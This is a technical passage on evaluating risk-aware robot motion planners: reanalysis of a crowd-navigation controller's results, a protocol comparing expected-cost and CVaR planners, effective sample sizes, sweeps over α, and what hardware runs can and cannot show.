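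Wang and colleagues' learned controller succeeded in 97% of runs, but it was slow. In a test that compared the full controller with versions missing one part, its successful runs averaged 14.4 seconds, against 6.4 seconds without the safety layer. With 30 obstacles, it took 16.3 seconds, against 5.9 for a plain learned policy, and 4% of its runs timed out. The main comparison lists only 6.9 seconds for the same controller with the same success and collision rates, but 14.4 seconds fits better with the 30-obstacle result.

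Much of the gain in the same tables comes from a better encoding of the crowd. A plain learned policy reached 58%, and a policy that used Wang and colleagues' scene encoding reached 80% without any safety layer. The safety layer therefore accounts for about 17 of the 39 points between 58% and 97%.

Tests on a real car add almost nothing to the estimates of these rates, because one successful drive is consistent with any collision rate up to 95%. The drive does show that the software runs on a full-size car in real time, which simulation alone cannot show.

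### A test protocol

A useful test has to separate the benefit of a risk measure from the benefit of a fairer penalty and of better maps. Four planners are enough:

1. expected cost on the nominal map, with a collision penalty that reflects the real loss;
2. expected cost over many possible maps, with the same penalty;
3. expected cost over the same maps, with the penalty multiplied by 1/α;
4. CVaR at α over the same maps, with the original penalty.

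| Comparison | What a difference measures |
|---|---|
| Expected cost on one map and on many maps | the value of planning for map errors |
| Expected cost over many maps with the original and the multiplied penalty | the value of counting collisions more heavily |
| Expected cost with the multiplied penalty and CVaR | what the risk measure itself adds |

Tests on robots that avoid moving obstacles should also include a planner with a fixed safety margin. If the CVaR planner beats only the planner that uses a single map, the designer can get most of the benefit from better maps and an ordinary solver.

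**Maps.** The designer draws the test maps separately from the planning maps. They should include some errors that the planning maps lack, such as all obstacles shifted together or a sensor that always reads too far to the left. Many maps with one run each are better than a few maps with many runs. With m runs per map and a correlation r between the results on the same map, N runs are worth only

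N / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones. For 20 maps with 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 400 runs are worth about 38.

The designer should test every planner on the same maps with the same random slips, and can then look only at the runs where two planners had different results. Suppose that on 400 maps, only the risk-neutral planner crashed on 30 and only the CVaR planner crashed on 10. If the two planners were equally likely to crash, 40 disagreements would split at least that unevenly about once in 500 tries, whatever happened on the other 360 maps.

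A single value of α can make either planner look good. The designer should run CVaR at several values, such as 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, and run expected cost with the matching penalties. Plotting collision rate against average cost gives one curve for each method. If the curves coincide, the risk measure adds nothing on this task. The collision rate may rise again at very small α, because CVaR stops distinguishing between risks larger than α. If the designer uses these runs to pick α, the final results should come from new maps.

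Every run ends in exactly one of four ways: the robot reaches the goal, collides, runs out of fuel, or gives up or times out. The test report should give all four rates with uncertainty intervals, the average cost over all runs, the average cost over the worst 5% of runs, and the fuel used in real, undiscounted units.

The three routes show why collisions alone are not enough. Suppose the designer runs 2,000 simulated trips per planner with a tank of 25, and the results match the true rates:

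| Planner | Route | Collisions (95% interval) | Out of fuel | Average cost, collision penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, penalty 100 | A | 20 (0.6% to 1.5%) | 0 | 21 |
| Expected cost with penalty 2,000, or CVaR at α = 0.05, with a limit on expected fuel | B | 0 (up to 0.2%) | 200 | 22, plus the cost of 200 strandings |
| CVaR at α = 0.05, with a limit on the CVaR of fuel | C | 4 (0.1% to 0.5%) | 0 | 24.2 |

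A designer who counts only collisions would choose B, despite its 200 strandings. Detecting the difference between A's 1% collision rate and C's 0.2% with 80% probability takes about 1,500 test trips per route, and detecting the difference between C's 0.2% and B's zero takes about 3,900.

**Aborted missions.** Before seeing the results, the designer should decide how many aborted missions are as bad as one collision. In the 2025 crowd simulations described earlier, fixing α at 0.01 instead of adapting it avoided about 5 collisions per 100 runs but left about 29 more missions unfinished, so the fixed version is better if a collision is worse than about six aborted missions. That is easily true for a delivery robot among pedestrians, but it may not be for a cheap robot in an empty warehouse.

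**Hardware runs.** Thirty collision-free runs on a real robot are consistent with a collision rate of up to about 10%, so hardware tests cannot replace simulated ones, but they can check the simulator's assumptions. On each run, the designer should log how often the wheels slip, how far obstacles are from their mapped positions, how long each decision takes and how much fuel each leg burns. If the real slip rate is 8% and the simulator uses 5%, the designer has to correct the simulator and repeat the whole comparison.
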